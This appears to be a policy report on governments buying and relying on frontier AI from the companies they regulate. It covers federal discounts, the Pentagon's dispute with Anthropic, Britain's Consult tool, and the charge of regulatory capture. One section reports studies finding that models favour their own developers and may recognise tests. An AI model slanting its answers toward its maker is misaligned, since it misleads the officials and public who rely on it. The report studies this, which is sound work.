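The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, started with nearly free offers. In August 2025 it announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Wants the U.S. Government to Use ChatGPT* noted that this could encourage agencies to choose OpenAI over its rivals, although GSA had just made Gemini and Claude easier to buy as well.

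Agencies pay by usage under the next federal agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. It removes a fee that is normally $15 per user per month and halves the cost of usage. Laura Stanton, a senior purchasing official quoted by GSA, called paying by use "the next logical step" and said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long procurement.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state and local governments, also with no minimum spending. The company estimated that governments would save $1 billion. If all of that comes from the discount, governments would still pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion for services with a list price of $2.5 billion.

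### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Civilian agencies were expanding their use of Claude while the Pentagon was trying to remove it. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. The company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

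The courts have since reached different conclusions about two separate measures. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked a risk designation, an order for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

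On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

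In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant the request because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so the September decision stands for now.

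Constantin (2026) pointed out in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* that California made its agreement with Anthropic in June, while the federal designation was in dispute. GSA's October discount is more striking because it came a month after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, so one part of the federal government was helping agencies buy from Anthropic while another was treating it as a security risk.

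The dispute shows that a government can also use its purchases to pressure a company. A customer may reasonably refuse a supplier's terms, but Hegseth threatened much more of Anthropic's business than the contract in question. A company that depended on government sales might have changed its product to keep them.

### What a steep discount does that a memorandum doesn't

A discount can affect more people in a government than a memorandum, which mostly affects the few officials who meet the company. It can give thousands of employees access to the company's product, and they become used to it even if no minister announces a partnership. OpenAI wrote in September that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements.

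Habit is the mildest form of dependence, since someone who can write prompts for Claude can soon learn to write them for ChatGPT. Replacing a model inside a government service takes longer because staff have to test the new one, rewrite instructions and software, and check its security. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove a product it considered dangerous. That period ended in early September, but on 25 September the Associated Press described the removal as ongoing, although the litigation may have slowed it.

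A discount also affects budgets, because officials plan around the lower price. Suppose a federal department has 10,000 ChatGPT users and spends $1 million a year on half-price usage. When the offer ends, the same usage would cost $2 million at today's standard prices and monthly fees would add $1.8 million, bringing the bill to $3.8 million. The department could use less or change suppliers, but either would be harder if it had already moved staff away from the work that ChatGPT does.

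A discount isn't necessarily a trap. Large buyers usually pay less, and a government that paid full price would be wasting public money. The current offers are less restrictive than fixed licences because agencies pay only for what they use. California can also use the competition between its two suppliers to bargain, at least where an agency hasn't built a service around one of them. Some of the benefits are probably real too. Constantin reported OpenAI's example of linguists in Minnesota who check translations drafted by ChatGPT and now take under 48 hours to finish work that used to take weeks.

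Regulation is at risk when enforcement against a supplier would disrupt the state's own services. For example, before asking a court to suspend a model that handled benefit claims, the attorney general would have to weigh the harm to claimants. California's recent purchases are probably too new to create this problem on a large scale. A memorandum creates it only if officials go on to use the product.

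### Whether separate offices keep the roles apart

California divides the work among several offices, but the division is less complete than it looks.

| Office | Role in overseeing the companies | Role as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, enforces SB 53, is suing OpenAI | No part in either statewide purchase |
| Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53 | Uses Claude for cybersecurity |
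| Department of Technology | Recommends changes to SB 53's definitions | Runs the purchasing portal and uses Claude |

Bonta, the attorney general, is the best protected because voters elect him separately from the governor, so Newsom can't dismiss him for suing a supplier. He sued OpenAI shortly before the technology department completed its purchase, which is good evidence that the purchase didn't restrain him. DSIT had no equivalent separation, because one secretary of state was responsible for AI policy, adoption and testing.

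Independence also allowed the technology department to buy from OpenAI two weeks after the state had accused the company of deceiving the public. The two positions are partly compatible, because Bonta's case is mainly about experimental models and his complaint acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases. The department should still have explained whether it had considered the allegations, but it doesn't appear to have done so publicly.

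OES and the technology department have closer conflicts of interest, and both answer to the governor who announced the Claude deal. An incident report from Anthropic could concern the same model that OES uses to protect state software. Outsiders would struggle to tell how OES handled the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 OES must publish an annual summary of incidents, but only in anonymised and combined form.

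The technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are so far above the revenue threshold that no plausible change would exempt them. Their smaller competitors have more at stake, because a lower threshold would impose costs on them that the state's two main AI suppliers already bear. The legislature makes the final decision, and nothing suggests that the discounts have influenced the department's advice. The department could still disclose its contacts with both companies when it publishes its first recommendations.

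## Making policy with tools and data from the companies it governs

Officials in some governments use AI tools to make policy as well as to run services. They use them to sort the public's responses to a proposal, write briefings for ministers or draft rules. The company that supplied the tool has an interest in the result if the policy concerns AI or another business that shares the company's owner. The clearest cases so far are Humphrey, a set of tools in the British civil service, and the US Department of Transportation's use of Google's Gemini.

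### Humphrey and the models behind it

The British government launched Humphrey in January 2025. It shares its name with Sir Humphrey Appleby, the fictional senior civil servant in the comedy *Yes, Minister*, as Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* pointed out. i.AI builds the tools, but not the language models that they run on. In June 2025 the Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* reported an FOI response that listed those models:

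- **Consult**, which analyses responses to consultations, used OpenAI's GPT models.
- **Lex and Parlex**, which help officials research law and Parliament, also used GPT.
- **Redbox**, which helps with everyday tasks such as preparing briefs, used GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Consult is the tool most clearly still in use. The government was still promoting it in September 2026 on an official page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The status of Redbox, Lex and Parlex is less clear. The list of models may also be out of date, since i.AI can switch models.

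### How Consult works, and how well

The same page estimates that the government spends £20 million a year on analysing some 500 consultations, and cites initial tests in which Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods. DSIT has published a record of how the tool works, and i.AI has described the parts that people do. Together they give this sequence:

1. A language model reads each written answer and judges whether it agrees or disagrees with the proposal.
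2. The tool generates a list of topics, merges similar ones and rewords any that take a side, so that the list is neutral.
3. The officials running the consultation add, edit or remove themes.
4. A language model assigns one or more of the final themes to every response.
5. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original answers.

i.AI has tested the fourth step on three live exercises. In the first, on Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) reported an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult chooses only A, Consult has found half the themes and added no wrong ones, which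 gives a score of 0.67.

The largest test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses in two phases. In the first phase, pairs of reviewers checked the same 17,000 responses and chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.710 between them. In the second, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.816. The evaluation concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. It also found that Consult was almost equally accurate for respondents with and without a disability.

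These are good results, but the comparison with people favors Consult. Reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, and they spent 19 seconds or less on about half of the responses. If two reviewers each changed a different quarter of Consult's answers, each would agree with Consult on three-quarters of the responses, but they would agree with each other on only half. The two scores also come from different phases, and experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

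The results for responses from an organised campaign also call for caution. When pairs of reviewers checked 1,000 answers to each of three questions, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with single reviewers and 500 answers per question, Consult scored 0.86. Consult is unlikely to have improved that much between phases, so the method of review or the list of themes probably explains much of the increase.

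A fairer test would be to have people who haven't seen Consult's answers code a sample from scratch. More evidence would be useful before officials reduce their own checking. DSIT has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, though it will still review the themes and use the dashboard to see how responses were sorted.

Other public bodies carry out more checks. For the Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* analysis, a research team had three models vote on the themes. Two team members then reviewed the results at least three times for each version of the models. The UK Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, researched public views on this use of AI before developing its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute.

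### Newton-Rex's objection and the government's reply

Ed Newton-Rex, who made the FOI request about Humphrey, runs Fairly Trained, a group that campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work without permission. He argued that the government can't regulate AI companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings as rapidly as possible". His immediate concern was copyright policy, which ministers were then deciding.

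The government replied that using the technology did not limit its ability to regulate it, and compared this to the NHS both buying and regulating medicines. The comparison is helpful but leaves out the main safeguard, which is that an agency separate from the NHS licenses medicines and can by law keep an unsafe one off the market. No British body has that power over an AI model, and in 2025 one department, DSIT, made AI policy, built Humphrey and tested the models.

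Newton-Rex's claim is too strong as well. Ministers backed away from OpenAI's preferred copyright exemption after civil servants had been using the company's models in Humphrey for more than a year. Using a company's product evidently doesn't prevent a government from deciding against that company. It may still make such decisions harder, but that weaker claim is more difficult to test.

None of Consult's three live tests concerned AI policy. Two of them covered water and disability benefits, in which OpenAI has no obvious stake. The conflict of interest would be much greater if officials used Consult to analyse responses to a proposal to regulate OpenAI. They could avoid it by choosing a model from a company that the proposal doesn't affect, or by having people do the analysis.

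### Gemini at the US Department of Transportation

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to draft regulations with Gemini, citing department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. The sample document Gemini produced appeared to lack the actual regulatory text.

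The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that he wanted a rule to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said, "We want good enough." One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

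The evidence that this plan existed is strong, but how far the department has carried it out is unclear. Neither the department nor Google commented to ProPublica. In April a Harvard law journal article, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), still described the plan as something the department was "reportedly" doing. By early December, apparently no published rule had been publicly identified as Gemini's work. Some of the talk may have been for show, since two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

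In an AI policy issued in July, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) promised a public inventory of its AI uses and more oversight of those with greater impact. If the department lists rule drafting in the inventory and names the rules, outsiders will be able to check much of this.

The Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg Law article. Former officials warned in the article that courts could overturn decisions made with AI. Newhouse (2026) reported similar concerns in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, that such decisions would be harder to explain and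 defend.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxis in the United States. The Transportation Department regulates the safety of Waymo's cars through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This creates a conflict of interest, which would become a practical problem if NHTSA's staff used Gemini to draft a rule on self-driving cars. ProPublica didn't mention Waymo, and there is no evidence that anyone has used Gemini for such a rule.

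They have had many chances to do so. In June the department proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Around the same time, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service because its cars had sped through construction zones (Transport Topics, 2026).

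A company's tools and data could influence policy in several ways. A tool's output could favour the company, or the government could come to depend on the tool so heavily that strict rules on the company would harm the government too. The company could also learn what officials are working on, and officials could rely on figures that only the company can provide. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

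### Slanted output

Some AI models favour the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models answered 25 types of question, including whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more, and other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance and adjusted for differences in how favourably each model answered about all companies and in how bad each story was.

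On this scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model is always as favourable as possible to its own company and as unfavourable as possible to other companies.

| Developer | Favouritism towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
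| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

OpenAI's models, which Consult used, showed a real but small favouritism, and Google's showed no sign of any. For all four developers whose models showed favouritism, the newest model was the least partial. That could be progress, or newer models could be better at recognising a test. The experiment doesn't show whether any company intended the bias.

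In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that a user would be unlikely to notice. In one test, the user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate.

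In another test, closer to sorting documents, they asked coding agents to grade texts that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to texts labelled as an older Claude model's than to those labelled as an OpenAI model's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of texts. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

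Models may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised a model's salary estimate by about 10%. An official who used a model to estimate the benefits of an AI policy might get an inflated figure whichever company supplied the model.

No published experiment appears to focus on whether models take sides on AI regulation. Finke and Casper included only one question about regulation among many, and it was about individual companies. These experiments also don't test Consult, which mostly assigns themes from a fixed list and so has less room to express an opinion than a model asked for advice. Redbox is more exposed to this bias, because an official could ask it to set out the arguments for a new law on AI.

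Officials can test for favouritism fairly easily by running the same documents through a model twice, swapping the companies' names the second time, and comparing the results. Removing the names before the analysis would be even simpler, though the model might still recognise a well-known company from the text.

### How a small error could hide a majority

A small bias in a tool that sorts consultation responses, even an unintended one, can change the headline result. In a hypothetical consultation, a government receives 10,000 responses to a proposal, and 52% of them oppose it. If the tool files 5% of those opposing responses as neutral and sorts the rest correctly, it will report 49.4% opposition, which is no longer a majority.

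| View | Actual responses | Reported responses |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 5,200 (52%) | 4,940 (49.4%) |
| Neutral | 1,000 (10%) | 1,260 (12.6%) |
| Support | 3,800 (38%) | 3,800 (38%) |

The tool has classified 97.4% of the responses correctly, but because it put 260 people in the wrong category, the government can no longer report that most respondents opposed the measure. The government might instead write, in good faith, that opinion was divided. A consultation isn't a vote, so ministers could go ahead either way, but that would be easier without a recorded majority against them.

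Some common checks would miss this error:

- **Overall accuracy.** In a random sample of 200 responses, reviewers would expect to find about five mistakes, which most people would consider excellent.
- **The ranking of views.** Opposition is still the most common view, so the order doesn't change.

i.AI relied partly on rankings to judge whether Consult's mistakes mattered. As an example of a difference that would worry it less, the Incubator for AI imagined counting the top theme 280 times instead of 300. That is an undercount of almost 7%, which is larger than the one in the illustration. Consult's real mistakes also tended to be omissions, since reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498.

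Better checks would look for the direction of the errors:

- **Sample each category separately.** About one in five of the responses filed as neutral would be from an opponent, so a sample of 200 from that group would contain about 41. Nobody could miss that.
- **Ask a tick-box question.** If respondents mark "support", "oppose" or "neither" themselves, officials can count the answers without AI and compare the totals with the tool's.
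- **Have people code a sample without seeing the tool's answers.** They would be less likely to accept a plausible "neutral" at a glance.
- **Use a second model from another company.** This would flag many of the 260 responses, unless both models made the same mistake.
- **Correct for the known error.** If testing shows that the tool misses 5% of opponents, dividing 4,940 by 0.95 gives the true figure of 5,200.

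Research on public comments supports this kind of checking. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which used 1,260 comments on an American food assistance rule, argues that the usual evaluation methods can't establish whether a model has represented the public faithfully. Models may be especially likely to misrepresent minority opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs, and every model was worse at representing people who thought their view was unusual.

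### Dependence that makes strict rules costly

Consult is too small to make ministers hesitate to regulate its supplier. Even if it saved the whole £20 million that consultation analysis is supposed to cost each year, the government could afford to lose that saving. i.AI has also published the code, which makes it easier to keep the tool and switch to another model.

The Transportation Department depends on Google much more. Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal business, announced in *Department of Transportation selects Google Workspace as new agency-wide collaboration suite* that more than 50,000 department employees were moving to Google's email, documents and other office software, with Gemini included. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the Transportation Department's technology transformation* (2025) put the five-year contract at up to $89 million, after a 71% discount. That is at most about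 $360 per employee per year, so the main obstacle to leaving would be moving 50,000 people's files and changing their work habits, rather than money.

A separate federal offer prices Google's wider set of AI tools at $0.47 per agency through 2026 (GSA, 2025). The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. If it gets used to drafting rules with fewer lawyers and more AI, it will struggle to go back.

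The department's dependence on Google doesn't seem to have protected Waymo so far. In July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers of self-driving cars about vehicles that obstructed police, ambulances and fire engines. Axios (2026) described Waymo as his obvious target. The department has also been loosening its rules on self-driving cars, but dependence on Google isn't needed to explain that, because the administration wants less regulation in general and the brake pedal proposal also helps Waymo's competitors.

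Being able to change suppliers gives a government only limited protection. It provides some power over a single company, as when GDS replaced OpenAI's model with Claude in GOV.UK Chat. That power is less useful when ministers consider a law that would affect every frontier company at once, because all the alternative suppliers would face the same costs. A government could therefore become more dependent on the industry as a whole even while it bargains well with each company.

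### What the supplier can learn

Officials who draft a rule in Gemini put unpublished policy on Google's computers. In a February privacy assessment, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) wrote that Google hosts the software, including Gemini, in its own data centres and directly controls processing and storage, and that the stored data is encrypted.

This shows only that Google holds the information. Nothing suggests that Google has looked at the department's drafts or passed anything to Waymo, and doing so would put its whole government business at risk. But an early draft of a rule on self-driving cars would be valuable to Waymo, which could prepare its lobbying or adjust its plans before competitors see it. The department could reduce the risk by keeping work on self-driving cars out of Gemini, or by requiring access logs that its own staff can inspect.

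This matters less for Consult, since consultation responses are mostly views that people wanted the government to hear. Redbox is more sensitive because briefs can reveal what ministers are considering.

Companies probably learn more from ordinary conversation with officials than from stored files. They send staff to help officials use their products, and those staff learn which projects are urgent and what officials find difficult. A Transportation Department official told Nextgov/FCW that her colleagues had been working "hand-in-hand with Google" on the move. Anthropic's engineers have worked with GDS in a similar way. None of this is improper, but companies that sell nothing to the government don't get the same view of its work.

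Governments may learn little about the supplier's product. *Notice & Comment*, an American blog on administrative law, argued that the purchasing rules for commercial products make it hard for agencies to demand information about how a model was trained. It concluded that agencies generally can't buy a model under those rules and also meet their legal duties when making regulations. That conclusion seems too broad when agencies use a model to draft regulations, because courts review the reasons an agency gives for a rule, and officials can check and rewrite a draft. It is more persuasive when a model has sorted the public's comments, because the agency then relies on the model to interpret what people wrote.

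### Company data as evidence

An AI company sometimes holds the best available figures on a policy question. The main example in the memoranda is Anthropic's Economic Index, which the company has offered to Britain, Australia and Singapore. It shows which tasks people use Claude for, in more detail and more quickly than most official surveys could.

But the Index covers only people who use Claude. If conversations about programming fell, programmers might need less help, or they might have moved to ChatGPT. The Index also can't show directly whether anyone lost a job. Anthropic decides which conversations to include, how to classify them and when to publish. Even if it falsifies nothing, those choices could influence policies that affect it, such as support for displaced workers or a tax on automation.

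No British or Australian policy appears to be based on the Index so far, so this is a risk for the future. The energy forecasts that Anthropic is to share with Australia may be a more immediate concern. A company that wants data centres benefits if planners expect high demand and build for it early. If the forecast proves too high, other electricity customers could end up paying for part of the unused capacity.

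Safety policy is even harder to make, because companies often know about an incident before anyone else, including Australia's cyber intelligence agency. Officials may also ask a company to interpret the evidence, as Cohere's memorandum allows them to do for defence policy.

Governments would know less if they refused company data. They can ask OpenAI and Google for figures comparable to Anthropic's, and have their statistical offices survey workers and employers regardless of which AI products they use, if any. They can also compare energy forecasts with the grid connections that companies have paid for. An official who cites a company's figure in a policy paper should also state who produced it and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

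## The charge of regulatory capture and how to test it

Critics of the memoranda often accuse governments of regulatory capture. Scholars reserve the term for policies that an industry has turned against the public interest, though in everyday use it can mean little more than closeness between officials and an industry. A government can sign memoranda with AI companies, buy their products and use their data without being captured in the scholarly sense. The charge has to be tested against particular policies, and Britain's dispute over training AI on copyright works has left an unusually full public record.

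### How an industry can capture its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit, because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. If a rule costs each of 60 million people £1 and gives three companies £20 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will notice. Stigler's examples included truck weight limits and occupational licences, which protected established businesses from competitors.

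The theory predicts that the largest AI companies will ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons too, points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades.

The usual complaint in Britain is the opposite, that companies have kept the rules weak or prevented them altogether. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture. Companies can do this by weakening a law, its application or its enforcement, which saves them money but doesn't necessarily keep anyone out of the market.

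Neither version requires bribery. In a chapter of the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to see problems the way the industry does. They may identify with people in the industry, respect their status or know them socially. An official influenced this way would sincerely deny it.

Informational capture arises from a regulator's dependence on the industry for facts and expertise. The law professor Wendy Wagner described one form of it, in which companies submit so much technical material that officials and other groups can't keep up. With frontier AI, the problem is more often that companies hold information nobody else has. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes hasty regulation dangerous, because lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for help. That is a fair warning against treating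 a new AI law as the obvious cure for capture, but it applies less to a law that gives public testers their own access to models, since such a law would reduce regulators' dependence on the companies.

### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to provide:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
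- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler had a much lower standard. He wrote that the "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy, so a rule that benefits an industry was probably meant to. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, will nearly always find them.

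Evidence of motive isn't enough to prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested man predicted. When OpenAI or Anthropic credits a memorandum with some later success, the claim is weak evidence for much the same reason, since it comes from an interested party.

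Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the high standard may miss real cases. Evidence of intent is mostly in private conversations and unpublished drafts, so a discreet company will be harder to catch than one that boasts. A charge that fails this test is therefore unproven but may still be true.

They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency, and weak if the regulation still does some good but less than it should. For example, if AISI softened its reports a little to keep its access to models, that would be weak capture, and closing AISI would leave the public worse off.

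### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about influence on American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and six with people at American civil society groups. Three more interviewees came from EU organisations and one from a British think tank. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The channels they mentioned most often were:

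| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to expertise or prestige | 7 |
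| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition.

The counts show which channels experts considered important, not how well each one works. The interviewers also showed people a list of channels first, which probably made them more likely to mention those channels. The most useful result for testing capture may be the interviewees' answers about what AI regulation should achieve. They gave 14 goals, and although preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, they otherwise agreed little on what the public interest is.

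Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They argue that companies and governments are together capturing AI regulation, and call this an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The largest groups were arguments made in public, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and companies' evasion of existing law.

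The total of 249 is not a count of cases of capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, and many of the mechanisms would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that ignores privacy law, for example, hasn't necessarily influenced that law. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people reading each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

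A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked directly at the information companies give regulators, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is some evidence against the idea that companies flood officials with technical material, at least in public comments.

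This result doesn't clear the memoranda of the charge of capture, because they operate mostly through meetings and emails that outsiders can't see. Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted, not what changed officials' minds, and they limit their conclusion to public comments. If anything, their result is an argument for holding more of the discussion in public, where other groups evidently contribute a good deal.

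### The charge against the memoranda

Applied to the memoranda, the charge has three premises:

1. The memoranda give companies access to officials that others don't get.
2. That access changes policy in the companies' favour.
3. The change harms the public.

Critics have argued for different parts of the charge. Tim Flagg's complaint about unequal access concerns the first premise, and Ed Newton-Rex's objection to Humphrey is closest to the second. Birhane and colleagues make the broadest charge, about the industry as a whole. The British government rejects the charge, saying that using a company's technology doesn't limit its ability to regulate the company.

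The first premise is largely true, since much of what the memoranda do is create channels to officials. But OpenAI and Google could get a meeting with a British minister long before they signed the memoranda, which may mainly have formalised access the companies already had.

Far less evidence supports the second premise. In Australia, officials consulted Anthropic on data centre policy while negotiating its memorandum, but nothing released so far shows that the policy changed as a result. Whether the third premise holds depends on the policy and on whose account of the public interest one accepts.

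A charge that depends on three premises is less certain than the best-supported of them. Suppose someone is 90% confident of the first premise, 40% confident of the second if the first is true, and 50% confident of the third if both are. Their confidence in the whole charge should be 18%. Even if more evidence of meetings and dinners raised the first figure to 100%, the total would rise only to 20%. Evidence about particular decisions is much more useful, and copyright provides some.

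### Copyright: from a preferred option to no option

Under British law, a developer that copies protected works in the UK to train an AI model generally needs permission. The exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research are narrow. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have wider exceptions, and American developers rely on the fair use defence, whose limits are still in dispute.

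British ministers wanted to loosen copyright law before the government signed the memoranda. In June 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a Conservative government proposed letting anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, including for commercial purposes. It dropped the plan in early 2023 after the creative industries protested.

Labour returned to the subject with a consultation that opened on 17 December 2024. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the consultation offered four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception from which rights holders could opt out, with some transparency about what developers had used. The government said it preferred the opt-out.

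That preference was more favourable to AI developers than the existing law, but no memorandum can have caused it, because DSIT didn't sign the first one until February 2025. Companies had other ways to make their case. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, recommended in January 2025 that rules on text and data mining be at least as competitive as the EU's.

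Peter Kyle signed that first memorandum, with Anthropic, twelve days before the copyright consultation closed. The text doesn't mention copyright, and nothing suggests that the two sides traded the memorandum for concessions on it. The timing was still poor, because thousands of people were writing to a department that was about to announce a partnership with one of the companies affected.

Kyle also met company leaders in person. The Guardian, using official records, reported that he dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025, while Parliament was arguing over the issue. Creators had access too, through working groups of AI companies, publishers and music companies that Kyle and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, brought together in July 2025. Without a record of what anyone said, these meetings are relevant mainly to the first premise.

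The creative industries also ran an effective campaign and had strong support in the House of Lords, where the film director Baroness Kidron led the opposition. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* describes how a data bill went back and forth between the two Houses until they agreed a compromise, under which the government would publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026.

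Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation rejected the government's proposed opt-out, and a progress statement in December 2025 reported that 3% of those who answered online supported it. Many responses repeated or built on template letters from interested organisations, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Some people in AI and research also criticised the proposal, but because they thought it would be more restrictive than other countries' rules and would fail to attract developers.

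In its March 2026 report, the UK government said it no longer preferred the opt-out. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries. By then DSIT had signed memoranda with four frontier AI companies. On the main question, policy moved away from the companies' position as the number of memoranda grew.

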